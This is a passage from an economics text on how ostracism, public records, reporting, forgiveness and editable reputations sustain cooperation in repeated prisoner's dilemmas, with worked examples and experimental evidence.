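In a game of exactly three rounds, everyone defects in the third. Without ostracism, this would destroy cooperation in the first two rounds as well. With ostracism, the certainty of defection in the last round makes the threat of expulsion credible, because a member gets zero in that round whether or not the other member is there and so loses nothing by expelling an offender. A player who defects in the second round gains 12 − 9 = 3 at once and loses 20δ in the third, so cooperating is at least as good if δ is 0.15 or more.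 A player who defects in the first round would also miss a round of cooperation worth 9, so the minimum δ for cooperating in that round is only about 0.10.

Those limits cover only the temptation to defect. Suppose Bob defects in the first round, so Ann should expel him at the start of the second. If she does, she works alone for a payoff of 1. If she spares him, she can defect while he cooperates and collect 12, after which he expels her. By sparing him, she gains 11 and loses 20δ, so she expels him only if δ is above 0.55. For two players, making the threat credible therefore takes much more patience than resisting temptation. This problem mostly disappears in a larger group, because another member would expel Bob anyway and Ann would gain nothing by sparing him.

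The model has a small inconsistency. It requires that defecting always yields a higher payoff than cooperating in a single round, and also that cooperation by all members is better than defection by all. A group of one cannot satisfy both conditions. Exempting such groups from the first condition fixes the problem, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen point out that this condition is not crucial to their proof.

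Their result depends on expulsion being worse than living among defectors. In the random-matching game, a stained player gets zero, but so does every strategic player in a known last period if no honest players are left to exploit. The threat of shunning therefore has no force in the second-to-last period. Expulsion, by contrast, still lowers a player's payoff by 20 in the last round, because the outcast loses access to something that members have even when nobody cooperates, such as the tribe's fishing lake. This loss of membership can keep the moral cost large until the final round, whereas it would shrink as the end approached if outcasts lost only cooperation.

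This also limits where the model applies. An oligopolist usually cannot expel a rival who cuts prices. If it could, it might do so without provocation, since the remaining firms would gain from having one fewer competitor. Fines don't fit the model either, because they benefit the people who impose them.

### A little morality

In the last round, members are willing to expel an offender only because they have nothing to lose by it. If voting took even a little effort, they would not bother. The threat for the second-to-last round would then fail, and so would earlier threats. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give the tax that pays for a prisoner's upkeep as an example of a direct cost that could have this effect. The game also has a second equilibrium, in which everybody always defects and nobody expels anyone.

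Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's remedy is "a little morality", a small pleasure in blackballing someone who broke the rules. Members then strictly prefer to punish in the last round, and backward induction extends the argument to the first. Permanent defection is no longer an equilibrium, and they conclude that Banishment becomes the only one. The same motive can also outweigh a small direct cost of voting.

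The moral cost m falls on a player who exploits someone, whereas this moral motive belongs to the person who punishes. It can also be much weaker. In the two-member example, guilt would have to be worth at least 3 to stop a player from defecting against a cooperator. If voting costs 0.1, any pleasure in punishing above 0.1 is enough, because the prospect of expulsion then deters defection. Reputation therefore still relies on some moral motivation, but a weak motive among punishers can replace strong guilt in every player.

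Kindness would not make the threat of shunning credible. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen observe that altruists might refuse to punish wrongdoers, which would prevent morality from enforcing cooperation. Honest players who always cooperated had the same effect in the random-matching game, because cheats earned payoffs by exploiting their generosity.

### Harmful customs

Ostracism can enforce a bad custom as easily as a good one. In an example by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, six people play two rounds without discounting and choose between customary and desirable behaviour. Each gets 25 if all follow the custom and 100 if all do the desirable thing. If their choices differ, those who do the desirable thing get 40 and the others get nothing. An ostracised player gets −150 in the second round.

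Without ostracism, everyone behaves desirably in both rounds and earns 200. Ostracism adds an equilibrium in which everyone follows the custom in the first round because they expect the others to expel anyone who breaks it. A rebel would get 40 − 150 = −110. A conformist gets 25 in the first round and 100 in the second, when there is no later punishment to fear. Everyone ends up with 125 instead of 200, even if nobody believes in the custom. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that employers might refuse to hire Black workers, or lenders refuse to charge interest, because they fear that others will stop trading with them. They also mention societies in which people fought duels to escape public contempt.

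An economist who watched the first round and assumed that players have a moral cost of defection would infer that it is at least 15, since they give up 40 for 25. That inference would be wrong, because no player has such a cost.

The same can happen with public records. Suppose that players start to treat a breach of some pointless custom as a stain, and that following the custom costs each player k per period. A player who conforms and cooperates then gets 1 − k per period. Someone who intends to break the custom may as well cheat today's partner too, for a payoff of b followed by nothing. Conforming is at least as good if

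(1 − k)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

At δ = 0.9 and b = 3, the custom can consume up to 70 per cent of the gains from cooperation before anyone prefers to break it. The formula for the endogenous moral cost therefore shows how strongly a community can enforce any given rule, but not whether the rule is moral in any other sense.

The better equilibrium still exists in both examples. Many theorists would expect people who can talk to one another to find it. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen are less confident, because historical accident may have settled which behaviour people expect.

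### Will the victim report it?

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, every group member knows who defected. In other settings, people may have to learn this from the victim. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, find that the harshest punishment can give victims a reason not to tell anyone.

The example has three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, on average λ times per unit of time, and everyone discounts future payoffs at rate r. At a meeting, each person chooses an effort a, which costs a² and gives the partner a + a². If both exert the same effort, each has a net gain of a. Someone who shirks while the partner works gains a + a², so the temptation to shirk grows with a. Outsiders do not see the meetings, but people can show one another evidence of past meetings. They can hide this evidence but not forge it.

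A pair that relies only on its own future dealings can sustain an effort of λ/r, because at that level the shirker's gain today, a², equals the value of the future it loses, λa/r. The next table uses λ = 1 and r = 0.5.

| How people learn of cheating | Highest effort that deters Ann from cheating Bob |
|---|---|
| They don't; each pair punishes alone | 2 |
| Everyone has to disclose everything | 4 |
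| Bob reports truthfully, but Ann can hide what she did | 2.57 |

The third figure is lower than the second because Ann may meet Carol before Bob does and cheat her too. It is still above 2, so permanent ostracism appears to help. But this result depends on Bob telling Carol the truth.

Suppose that Ann has cheated Bob, and Bob now meets Carol. If Bob reports Ann, he and Carol will both shun her forever. They will then have only each other as partners and can sustain an effort of just 2, which is worth 6 to Bob, counting future meetings. If he says nothing, Carol will work at 2.57 because she thinks no one has cheated. Bob can then shirk and collect 2.57 + 2.57², or about 9.2, so he prefers to hide Ann's offence and cheat Carol.

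Bob is willing to punish Ann, but losing her leaves only Carol to punish him, so he has less reason to behave well and would rather Carol did not know it. He tells the truth only if the effort is no higher than 2, which the pairs could have managed without ostracism. Ali and Miller prove that in larger groups too, permanent ostracism never gives anyone more than separate pairs would. If people meet at fixed intervals instead of random times, permanent ostracism can do slightly better, but the advantage vanishes as the intervals become shorter.

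This problem is much smaller in the very large population used earlier to derive m. Losing one cheat as a future partner makes no noticeable difference to the victim, whose clean record still gives access to everyone else, so the victim has no reason to hide the offence. But a strategic victim gains nothing by reporting it either, and even a small fee or the fear of revenge could keep that victim silent. Experiments could test whether real victims will pay to report.

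If honest victims report on principle and strategic ones never do, only defections against honest partners will mark a defector's record. Voluntary reporting could therefore produce Lukyanov and Li's marking rule without anyone having to identify who is honest, but it would deter defection just as weakly as that rule does.

Institutions can make reporting easier. Ali and Miller show that permanent ostracism works again if everyone knows when two people met and the parties hold evidence of what happened, because silence then looks suspicious. Traders could make their meetings known by filing a signed and dated notice of each deal in a public register. But the scheme fails if the notice is the only evidence, because the cheat and the victim would both prefer to claim that the deal went well.

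Reducing the number of people who are tempted to cheat also helps. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that when both sides of a trade can gain by cheating, traders report truthfully only if the volume of trade is low. If only one side is tempted, the need for truthful reports does not limit trade. A market might therefore do better if one side moves first, for example by paying in advance, though this would no longer be the simultaneous game studied here.

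### The case for forgiveness

Ali and Miller's main remedy in the 2016 paper is to let offenders back in. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can expect to work with her again. He would risk that future relationship as well as his current one if he cheated Carol, since he might still be an outcast when Ann returns. He therefore has more reason to tell Carol the truth and cooperate with her.

They prove that temporary ostracism can do strictly better than permanent ostracism if r is below 2λ(n − 3), where n is the number of people. With λ = 1 and r = 0.5, a group of four is large enough. Their construction readmits each offender at a separate random time. If all offenders returned at the same time, Bob would lose nothing by joining Ann among the guilty, and the construction would not improve on permanent ostracism.

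This argument for forgiveness depends on reports being voluntary. When everyone has to disclose everything, permanent ostracism is the most effective punishment, as earlier theorists had assumed. So if a public record updates automatically, the argument gives no reason to forgive, although the possibility of mistaken stains may still provide one.

Shunning can deter cheating even if cheaters are eventually forgiven, provided it lasts long enough. At δ = 0.9 and b = 3, three periods of shunning reduce the cheater's discounted payoff by 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44, more than the gain of 2 from cheating.

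Offenders might also regain good standing by making amends. Ali and Miller describe an arrangement for three people in which guilty players work while an innocent partner shirks. Under the most stable rules in the study by Peña and colleagues, people in bad standing likewise cooperate to make amends. In the random-matching game, an offender who makes amends gives up the usual payoff of 1 in each match and also loses ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5, the offender loses 1.5 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 2.57, over two periods, so the punishment can be one period shorter than ordinary shunning.

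But the simple marking rule does not allow for amends. When a stained player cooperates to make amends, the clean partner defects, and the rule would record this as exploitation. To avoid this, observers would also need to know that the cooperator was stained at the time, as they do under stern-judging.

How people respond to the length of an exclusion may depend on who chose it. In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Marie Claire Villeval found in an experiment that longer exclusion made people more cooperative after their return, but only when the group had not chosen the length. When the group voted on the length, a quicker return reduced retaliation.

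## When records are missing, wrong or manipulated

The endogenous moral cost is largest when every defection damages a player's reputation, cooperation never does, and all future partners can see that reputation. Missing, mistaken or manipulated records reduce the cost because they make a defector's future more like a cooperator's.

### No record

Suppose players in a very large population know nothing about one another's past. Whether a player cooperates or defects today, tomorrow's partner is drawn from the same population and cannot tell what the player did. The full term δV′ then appears in both entries of the value function and cancels, so defecting does not reduce the player's future payoff, however patient the players are.

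In a small group, contagious punishment restores part of the penalty for defecting. Suppose a group has four players, b = 3 and δ = 0.9, and a cheated player defects against everyone afterwards. After Ann defects against Bob, two of the four players are defecting. In the next period, Ann and Bob meet each other with probability one third, and the defection doesn't spread. Otherwise they meet the other two players, Ann collects 3 again, and all four defect from then on. Ann's expected total payoff from the period after her first defection is 2.86, compared with 10 if she had kept cooperating. Defecting therefore reduces her future payoff by 0.9 × (10 − 2.86), or about 6.4, compared with 9 under a perfect public record.

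The cost falls to 5.2 in a group of six. In a group of 1,000, a defection takes at least ten periods to reach everyone, because the number of defectors can at most double each period. A player who starts defecting earns at least 18 in total, compared with 10 for cooperating, so the threat doesn't deter defection unless players are much more patient.

The threat also has to be credible. In *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) explains why a cheated player may prefer not to punish: defecting spreads the contagion, which will soon hurt that player too. In the group of four with b lowered to 1.2, Bob gives up 0.2 today if he cooperates once more and meets a player whom the contagion has not reached. Meanwhile Ann meets the fourth player, so next period Bob has a one in three chance of meeting the only cooperator left and collecting 1.2. That chance is worth 0.36 today, more than the 0.2 he gave up. Bob also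 risks meeting Ann and losing ℓ, but if ℓ is below 0.32, he does better by continuing to cooperate.

Michihiro Kandori, who proposed the contagious strategy in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), avoided the reluctance to punish by assuming that the loss ℓ is large enough, but the ℓ required becomes implausibly large as the group grows. However, Gioffré and Tampieri show in *Community enforcement and the cost of cooperation* (2025) that this reluctance arises only when cooperators give up little to benefit their partners. If a cooperator gives up at least half of what the partner gains, cheated players prefer to punish at any group size and any discount factor. The group of four fits this pattern, since with b = 3 Bob would give up 2 by sparing someone and could gain back at most 0.9.

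Glenn Ellison found a more general solution in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each period, a random signal seen by everyone may trigger an amnesty, which returns all players to cooperation. Slowing the contagion is then less valuable, because it may end anyway. An amnesty also weakens the deterrent, so its chance must not be too high. In the example with b = 1.2, suppose punishment has a 40 per cent chance of continuing each period. Starting a contagion then lowers a player's payoff by about 0.24, which is still more than the gain of 0.2. The benefit of slowing one falls from 0.36 to 0.14, so Bob now punishes whatever the value of his ℓ.

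Bob's case is the hardest, since he knows that only one other player is defecting. Ellison proved that players become more willing to punish as more others defect, because one extra defector then makes less difference.

Patient players don't even need the random signal if they split the game into several separate ones. If a period is a day, for example, a player who was cheated on a Monday could defect only on later Mondays. The relevant discount factor is then 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which is high enough to deter the first defection and low enough to make Bob punish it.

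Under Kandori's contagion strategy, a single mistaken defection eventually destroys all cooperation. If the strategy includes amnesties, patient players still cooperate almost all the time when mistakes are rare and independent. But if some players always defect, others may see so many defections that they don't expect cooperation to resume after an amnesty.

The strategy also requires that punishers gain from punishing. In many trades only the seller can cheat, and a cheated buyer who thinks that most sellers are still honest gains nothing by refusing the next one. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solve this by delaying the punishment. Cheated buyers keep trusting at first, while any seller who has cheated keeps cheating and so turns more buyers into future punishers. All sellers then supply poor goods for a scheduled phase. Refusing to buy now saves the cheated buyers money, so they start to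 refuse and never trust again. If nobody cheated, good trade resumes after this phase. The method works if the community is large and its members are very patient, but it seems far too complicated to describe how real buyers behave.

### False stains and missed defections

Even a public record can be wrong. Let ε be the probability that a player who cooperates gets a stain by mistake, and let d now be the probability that a defection leaves one. For the moment, set aside meetings with stained partners, so that everyone a clean player meets cooperates. The value of a clean record satisfies V = 1 + δ(1 − ε)V, which gives

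V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − ε)).

A player who defects once gets b + δ(1 − d)V. Compared with cooperating, this player gains b − 1 today and faces an expected penalty of

δ(d − ε)V.

The table gives this penalty at δ = 0.9. With b = 3, it must be at least 2 to deter defection.

| Chance that a defection leaves a stain (d) | No false stains | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.00 | 5.90 | 4.26 |
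| 50% | 4.50 | 2.79 | 1.89 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.24 | 0.71 |

Missed defections reduce the penalty in proportion, so if half of all defections go unrecorded, the penalty halves. False stains at the same rate reduce it more, because they narrow the gap between the treatment of cooperators and defectors and also make a clean record less valuable, since its owner may soon lose it anyway. In the middle row, a false-stain rate of 5 per cent lowers the penalty from 4.50 to 2.79. The narrower gap alone would lower it to 4.05, and the rest of the drop comes from V falling from 10 to 6.90. At d = 0.5, players stop cooperating once the false-stain rate exceeds about 9.3 per cent.

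Longer careers strengthen deterrence only up to a limit. At ε = 0.10 and d = 0.5, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.91 is enough to restore cooperation. But as δ approaches 1, the penalty approaches (d − ε)/ε and never exceeds it. Deterrence therefore requires d to be more than b times ε, however patient the players are. If b is 3 and one cooperator in five gets a false stain, recording half of all defections is not enough to deter anyone.

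Including stained partners weakens the penalty further, because false stains also leave fewer people to cooperate with. Suppose players discount only for the risk of leaving, and false stains arise only when two clean players meet. At ε = 0.05, a quarter of the population is stained in the steady state, even though nobody has cheated a clean partner. The penalty drops from 2.79 to 2.27, and the highest false-stain rate that players can tolerate drops from 9.3 to about 6.3 per cent.

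In Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model of joint efforts that sometimes fail by bad luck, the best response to unreliable evidence can be to act on less of it. A random draw decides whether a failure counts as a dispute, and only disputes turn a cooperator into a permanent defector. If nine in ten honest efforts succeed, b is 1.2 and players survive each period with probability 0.9, fewer than 3 per cent of failures need to count as disputes.

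The same policy works here if the penalty is larger than necessary. Suppose the record-keeper discards one report in three at random when ε = 0.05 and d = 0.5. The penalty falls from 2.79 to 2.08, which still deters defection, and the value of a clean record rises from 6.90 to 7.69. Discarding reports helps cooperators but does not strengthen the deterrent, so it is no use to a community whose penalty is already too small.

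These calculations assume a single public record, so an error misleads everyone in the same way. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out exactly which norms remain stable in that case when people make mistakes. Errors are harder to manage when people judge each other privately. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that an initial disagreement about one person can multiply. If Bob mistakenly thinks that Ann is a cheat and shuns her, people who think well of Ann may wrongly conclude that Bob is a cheat.

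### Clearing the record

A community may also delete stains on purpose. Li and Lukyanov examine this in their two-period model by letting a stain disappear with probability ρ before its owner's second match. The moral cost for a young player falls to

(1 − ρ)b(π + (1 − π)x),

where x is again the cutoff. Clearing also puts some exploiters back among the old players with clean records, which makes a clean partner less likely to be honest. Both changes discourage cooperation, whatever share of strategic players the young expect to cooperate.

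The effect of clearing stains on the equilibrium cutoff depends on whether the equilibrium is stable. With b = 1.5 and π at 40 per cent, clearing 10 per cent of stains lowers the stable cutoff from 0.41 to 0.17. If a sixth or more are cleared, no strategic player cooperates.

With b = 3 and π = 55 per cent, clearing 3 per cent of stains raises the tipping point from 45 to 60 per cent, which makes full cooperation harder to reach. Clearing slightly more than 6 per cent eliminates the cooperative equilibrium.

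If every stain disappears, strategic players always defect in both cases. But this model has no mistaken stains, so it leaves out the main reason for clearing stains. In the repeated game with ε = 0.05 and d = 0.5, clearing 5 per cent of stains each period raises the value of a clean record from 6.90 to 7.63, because a player can recover from an unlucky stain. The penalty falls to 2.13, which is still enough to deter defection. Clearing 10 per cent lowers the penalty to 1.72, and players start to defect.

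### When players edit their own records

Players may also delete defections from their own records. Pei's model covers cases such as a restaurant that pays unhappy customers to remove their reviews. Pei cites a finding that only 0.07 per cent of eBay reviews were negative, although far more buyers were dissatisfied. If a record lists only defections and its owner can erase them for free, a defector looks just like a cooperator, so defecting carries no reputational penalty.

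In Pei's model, each action produces a signal, and players can erase any of their signals but cannot invent new ones. Partners see the signals that remain, but not the player's age. Pei proves that players with sufficiently long lives almost never cooperate, even though they can only build a record of many good signals by earning them.

The proof starts from the fact that a player can always erase the latest signal and enter the next period with today's record. The value of the record therefore never falls from one period to the next. Since a player can always defect and erase the evidence, they cooperate only if cooperating raises the record's value. The discounted increase must at least cover what the player gives up by cooperating today, which is b − 1 against a cooperator and ℓ against a defector.

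These increases cannot go on forever, because the value of a record has a maximum. Take b = 3, ℓ = 1 for everyone and a time preference of 0.9, and suppose that players live so long that δ is also about 0.9. A record is worth at least zero and at most 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. A player gives up at least 1 by cooperating, so each act of cooperation must raise the record's value by at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A player therefore cooperates, on average, in at most 27 periods over a lifetime. If lives last 1,000 periods on average, players cooperate less than 3 per cent of the time, and if they last 10,000, less than 0.3 per cent.

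This reverses the usual effect of survival. A longer expected life gives a defector more to lose when records are reliable, but if players can edit their records, it also means that most of them have already earned the best record they can get and have no further reason to cooperate. The result also requires players to have some time preference. If β = 1, as in the simple setup chosen earlier, the same reasoning shows only that cooperation cannot exceed 95 per cent.

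Very short-lived players don't cooperate either, because they have too little to gain from future play. For lives of intermediate length, Pei constructs an equilibrium with juniors, who have no good signal yet, and seniors, who have at least one. Seniors always defect. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with other juniors.

In the earlier example (β = 0.95, s = 0.8 and b = 3), if ℓ is 0.5 for everyone, about 23 per cent of players are juniors and 19 per cent of all actions are cooperative. A junior's future is worth 1.80 and a senior's 2.92. If signals are accurate, each player cooperates only once, to become a senior, and exploits juniors from then on. The good signal is therefore evidence of that one act more than of good character. If the average life is longer than 95 periods, juniors become so scarce that seniority is not worth the initial cooperation, and this equilibrium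 disappears.

The two-group equilibrium also requires b − 1 to exceed ℓ. Juniors must be more willing to cooperate with a senior, who will exploit them, than with another junior, whom they could exploit. If ℓ is at least b − 1, players who can erase signals never cooperate, whatever their lifespan, in any equilibrium that survives small private variations in payoffs. By contrast, reliable records of a player's own actions support cooperation only when ℓ is large.

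Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, reported that cooperation is impossible if players can erase their records. This does not contradict Pei's result, because they considered only strict equilibria, in which each player has a single best action, whereas Pei's juniors are indifferent when they meet each other.

Some players may be able to add favourable signals, for example by writing their own reviews, but not erase bad ones. The same proof then applies in reverse. A player could have added tomorrow's extra signals today, so the value of a record never rises. Shunning anyone with a bad signal still works if signals are accurate. When they are noisy, the value of even a cooperator's record falls towards the minimum, and long-lived players again almost never cooperate.

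A platform could wipe some records at random each period, which would turn their owners back into newcomers and shorten effective lifespans. This could prevent the near-total collapse of cooperation, but full cooperation would remain impossible. Blocking a few of the players' own attempts to erase records would help little, because cooperation among long-lived players still collapses almost completely when most attempts succeed.

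### Starting again with strangers

A defector can also abandon a record instead of editing it, and return under a new name. If newcomers enjoy full trust, the new record is worth as much as the old one, so the defector loses nothing by switching. At δ = 0.9 and b = 3, it takes three periods of shunning to deter cheats, so the community must shun every newcomer for three periods. Honest newcomers then lose 27 per cent of the value of a full career, even if nobody ever cheats.

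Pairs who are free to separate can impose such a delay without any records, by defecting for their first T periods together. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2005), in *Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier draft of their paper on separable pairs, work out what the delay costs. If players discount only for the risk of leaving, the average payoff per period is s^(2T), because a pair reaches the cooperative phase only if both members survive T periods. A defector's expected loss from starting again is

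s² + s⁴ + … + s^(2T).

The next table uses s = 0.9. With b = 3, the loss must again be at least 2.

| Waiting periods (T) | Average payoff per period | Loss from cheating an established partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1.998 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2.43 |

Waiting three periods is not quite enough to deter cheating, so new partners must wait four, and players give up more than half of the gains from cooperation. Each extra period deters cheating more only because it makes new relationships worse for everyone.

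A population of defectors is easier to reform without records than with them. If everyone defects and immediately leaves their partner, a few people can do better than the rest by defecting in the first period, staying with their partner and then cooperating. They lose nothing against ordinary defectors and gain when they meet one another.

Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, restate and extend a model they published in 1996, in which partners can also choose how much to cooperate. Let v(x) be the payoff when both partners cooperate at level x, and let g(x) be the extra gain from cheating at that level. If V₀ is the value of a new relationship and V_(t+1) the value of the present one next period, both as averages per period, cheating does not pay if

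δ(V_(t+1) − V₀) ≥ (1 − δ)g(x_t).

A constant level of cooperation makes the left-hand side zero, so relationships have to improve with time. Suppose that v(x) = x and g(x) = 2x² for levels up to 1, so that full cooperation has the same payoffs as in the example with b = 3. At δ = 0.9, a new relationship can be worth at most 0.78. The quickest route to full cooperation that reaches this value has two periods with no cooperation, one at a level of about 0.6, and full cooperation after that. With no cooperation in the third period either, the relationship would be worth 0.73.

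Partners can also make starting over harder by exchanging wasteful gifts, such as expensive engagement rings or lavish business dinners. A shortage of new partners would have the same effect.

But every pair has a reason to skip the slow start. The delay deters cheating because other pairs also start slowly, so two new partners would prefer to cooperate fully at once while everyone else still delays. If all pairs did this, a cheater would lose nothing by starting again with a new partner, and cooperation would collapse.

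In Ghosh and Ray's model, some people are habitual cheats who care only about today's payoff. New partners therefore have their own reason to start with a small test, such as a lender's trial loan to a new client, because it shows whether the other person is a cheat before much is at stake. The cheats also make it slower to find another good partner, which lowers the value of starting again.

Suppose that a person exploited at level x loses x, and that the first test is as small as possible. A pair can then move straight from the test to full cooperation if at least 61 per cent of the people looking for partners are cheats. If only half are, the pair can sustain a cooperation level of about 0.82. Cheats can be a smaller share of the whole population, because they keep losing partners and returning to the search. Within this range, someone who betrays a partner loses less when more of the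 searchers are trustworthy, because a replacement is easier to find.

Some evidence supports gradual trust. Ghosh and Ray cite studies of credit in several developing countries in which borrowers get better terms the longer they stay with a lender. They also cite a study of Kenyan rose exporters, who missed promised deliveries during a period of political violence but cut back less for clients they had supplied longer.

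People online often deal with many partners at once, so starting slowly in each relationship may not be practical. Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica (2013), in *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks*, study a network in which anyone can take a new identity and each player treats all current partners alike. Cheated partners cut the link, and finding replacements takes time. Defectors therefore keep losing partners, while cooperators accumulate a network that they stand to lose if they defect.

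Depending on the payoffs, everyone may cooperate, nobody may, or cooperators and defectors may coexist in fixed proportions. Cooperators sometimes have to turn down some offers of new links at random, even though any offer could come from another cooperator. These refusals hurt defectors more than cooperators, because defectors lose all their links every period and depend on strangers to replace them.

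## Telling a reputational cost from a moral cost

A seller may deal honestly to protect their reputation or to avoid feeling guilty, and in an ordinary sale both motives lead to the same behaviour. An observer can tell the motives apart only when one changes and the other does not. The table lists five situations where this happens.

| Situation | Reputational cost | Fixed moral cost |
|---|---|---|
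| Nobody can learn what the player did | Zero | m |
| Everyone knows that this is the last round | Zero | m |
| The chance of another round falls from 90 to 80 per cent | Falls from 9 to 4 | m |
| The player already has a permanent stain | Zero | m |
| Players expect less cooperation from others | Falls | m, but defectors incur it less often because they meet fewer cooperators |

The figures in the third row assume that clean players always cooperate with one another and that future payoffs are discounted only for the risk that the game ends.

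As in the one-shot game, a moral cost must be at least b − 1 to stop someone from exploiting a partner who is certain to cooperate. But people may also cooperate by mistake, so cooperation when no future rounds remain is not necessarily evidence of conscience.

The payoffs below are again scaled to 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, so that experiments with different stakes are comparable. Subjects cannot see whether a partner is honest in the model's sense, so the moral cost here applies to exploiting anyone who cooperates.

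### When nobody can find out

*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) came close to removing reputation. Forty students each played 20 one-shot games, each against a new opponent. The order of the matches prevented a player's actions from influencing any later opponent, even indirectly, so even contagious punishment was impossible. With b at 1.44 and ℓ at 0.78, players cooperated 38 per cent of the time in the first ten games and 22 per cent in the last ten.

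Cooper and colleagues then sorted the players by their choices in the last ten games. They classed the five who cooperated more than half the time as altruists and the 34 who cooperated less than half the time as egoists. One player cooperated exactly half the time. The egoists still made 48 of the 89 cooperative choices because there were so many of them. Cooper and colleagues treat those 48 choices as mistakes. On that reading, a moral motive explains less than half of the cooperation that remained without reputation.

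How large a moral motive must be to make cooperation worthwhile depends on its form. Cooper and colleagues describe it as a "warm glow", a bonus for cooperating with anyone. In a population where 22 per cent cooperate, a bonus of about 0.70 is enough. A moral cost of exploiting cooperators would have to be about 3.2, because a defector would incur it only when the partner cooperates, in 22 per cent of games.

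In two other experiments, players were repeatedly matched at random within a group and knew nothing about one another's past. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, used groups of 14 for this part of their 344-subject study. Kamei and Nesterov (2024), in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner’s dilemma game*, studied 360 students in groups of eight.

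| Experiment | Gain from exploiting a cooperator (b − 1) | Chance of another round | Cooperation without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamei and Nesterov | 0.33 | 95% | 35% |
| Cooper and colleagues, last ten games | 0.44 | None with the same partner | 22% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 1 | 90% | 7.5% |

Across the three experiments, cooperation falls as the temptation to defect rises, as one would expect if people differ in how much exploiting others troubles them. But the experiments used different groups and rules, so they are weak evidence for this pattern. In the two repeated games, selfish players might also cooperate for fear that defecting would cause defection to spread through the group.

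Fear of starting a contagion of defection probably explains little of the cooperation. Kamei and Nesterov calculate that with a 95 per cent chance of another round, a cheated player can gain by delaying the contagion. The threat of contagion would be credible only if the chance were below 84 per cent. Duffy and Ochs also tried groups of six, in which a contagion returns to its source sooner, and found no more cooperation than in groups of 14.

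Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, got a more hopeful result with groups of four. They ran eight sessions of 20 subjects, with the same payoffs and chance of continuing as Kamei and Nesterov. Cooperation was high and rose with experience, even when players knew only what had happened in their own matches. But in a group of four, the next partner is the same person one time in three, so these players were barely strangers, and a cheated player could often retaliate against the cheat directly.

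### What a record adds

Kamei and Nesterov let players report what their partners had done. The computer passed on only true reports. In some groups a report reached only the partner's next partner, while in others every later partner could see it. Reporting was free in some groups and cost one point (about 0.07 on the scale used here) in others.

Cooperation rose from 35 per cent without reports to 50 per cent with free reports to the next partner, and to 58 per cent with free reports to all later partners. When reports cost a point and reached only the next partner, cooperation was not significantly higher than without reports. Reports that cost a point but stayed on file for later partners did raise cooperation, although players needed several games to learn how to use them.

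A reputational cost explains this pattern fairly well. When reports were costly and reached one partner, cooperators reported 39 per cent of the defectors they met. Suppose the next partner shuns anyone with a bad report and would otherwise have cooperated. A defector then expects to lose 0.39 × 0.95, or about 0.37, slightly more than the 0.33 gained by defecting. Many next partners would have defected anyway, so the true loss was probably smaller than the gain. With free reports, cooperators reported 76 per cent of defectors, which raises the expected loss to 0.72 under the same assumptions.

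If a fixed moral cost were all that mattered, the price of a report would not directly affect cooperation. It could still have an indirect effect, because people with a conscience may cooperate more readily when they expect others to.

The players shunned defectors less strictly than the model assumes. Kamei and Nesterov estimated which rules best fitted the players' choices. When all reports stayed on file, about 31 per cent of players followed a rule based on the partner's record if reporting was costly, and 49 per cent if it was free. The most common of these rules was to cooperate if the partner had cooperated in at least half of the reported rounds. Under that rule, a single defection often went unpunished, so δV′ overstates how much these players lost from a first defection.

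Duffy and Ochs found that records helped much less. Telling players what their partner had done in the previous round did not raise cooperation significantly. Telling them the average payoff in their partner's previous match did raise it significantly, but cooperation still averaged below 20 per cent. One reason may be that players gained more by defecting in this game. A defector gains 1 and loses at most 0.9 from one round of shunning. In Kamei and Nesterov's game, a defector gains only 0.33 and loses up to 0.95.

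Camera and Casari's results fit less well with a theory in which strangers punish cheats. Publishing everyone's history under an identifying number raised cooperation, but publishing all the actions in a group without identities did not. Subjects tended to defect against people who had cheated them personally and to ignore what a partner had done to others. The kind of reputational cost derived here depends on strangers responding to what a partner has done to others.

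### Paying to report

In theory, a strategic victim should not pay even a small fee to report a cheat.

In *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter*, Kamei and Putterman (2015) had subjects play two prisoner's dilemmas, each against a different partner. Subjects chose one action for both games in advance. After the first game, they could report their partner's choice to that partner's next opponent, who could then change their own action. The reporter would never meet either of them again. Even so, most cooperators who had met a defector paid to report the defection.

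Such a report can deter selfish players. Suppose that everyone else cooperates, that a warned opponent defects, and that a defection is reported with probability d. A defector earns b in the first game and an expected (1 − d)b in the second, while a cooperator earns 2 in total. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

d ≥ 2 − 2/b.

At b = 1.5, two thirds of defections must lead to a report. If b is above 2, even reporting every defection is not enough in so short a game.

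Kamei and Putterman also paid subjects for accurate guesses about how others would cooperate and report. Given these guesses, almost every decision to defect maximised the player's own earnings. Many decisions to cooperate did too, but in a substantial number of cases players gave up money to cooperate, so they had some other reason for doing so.

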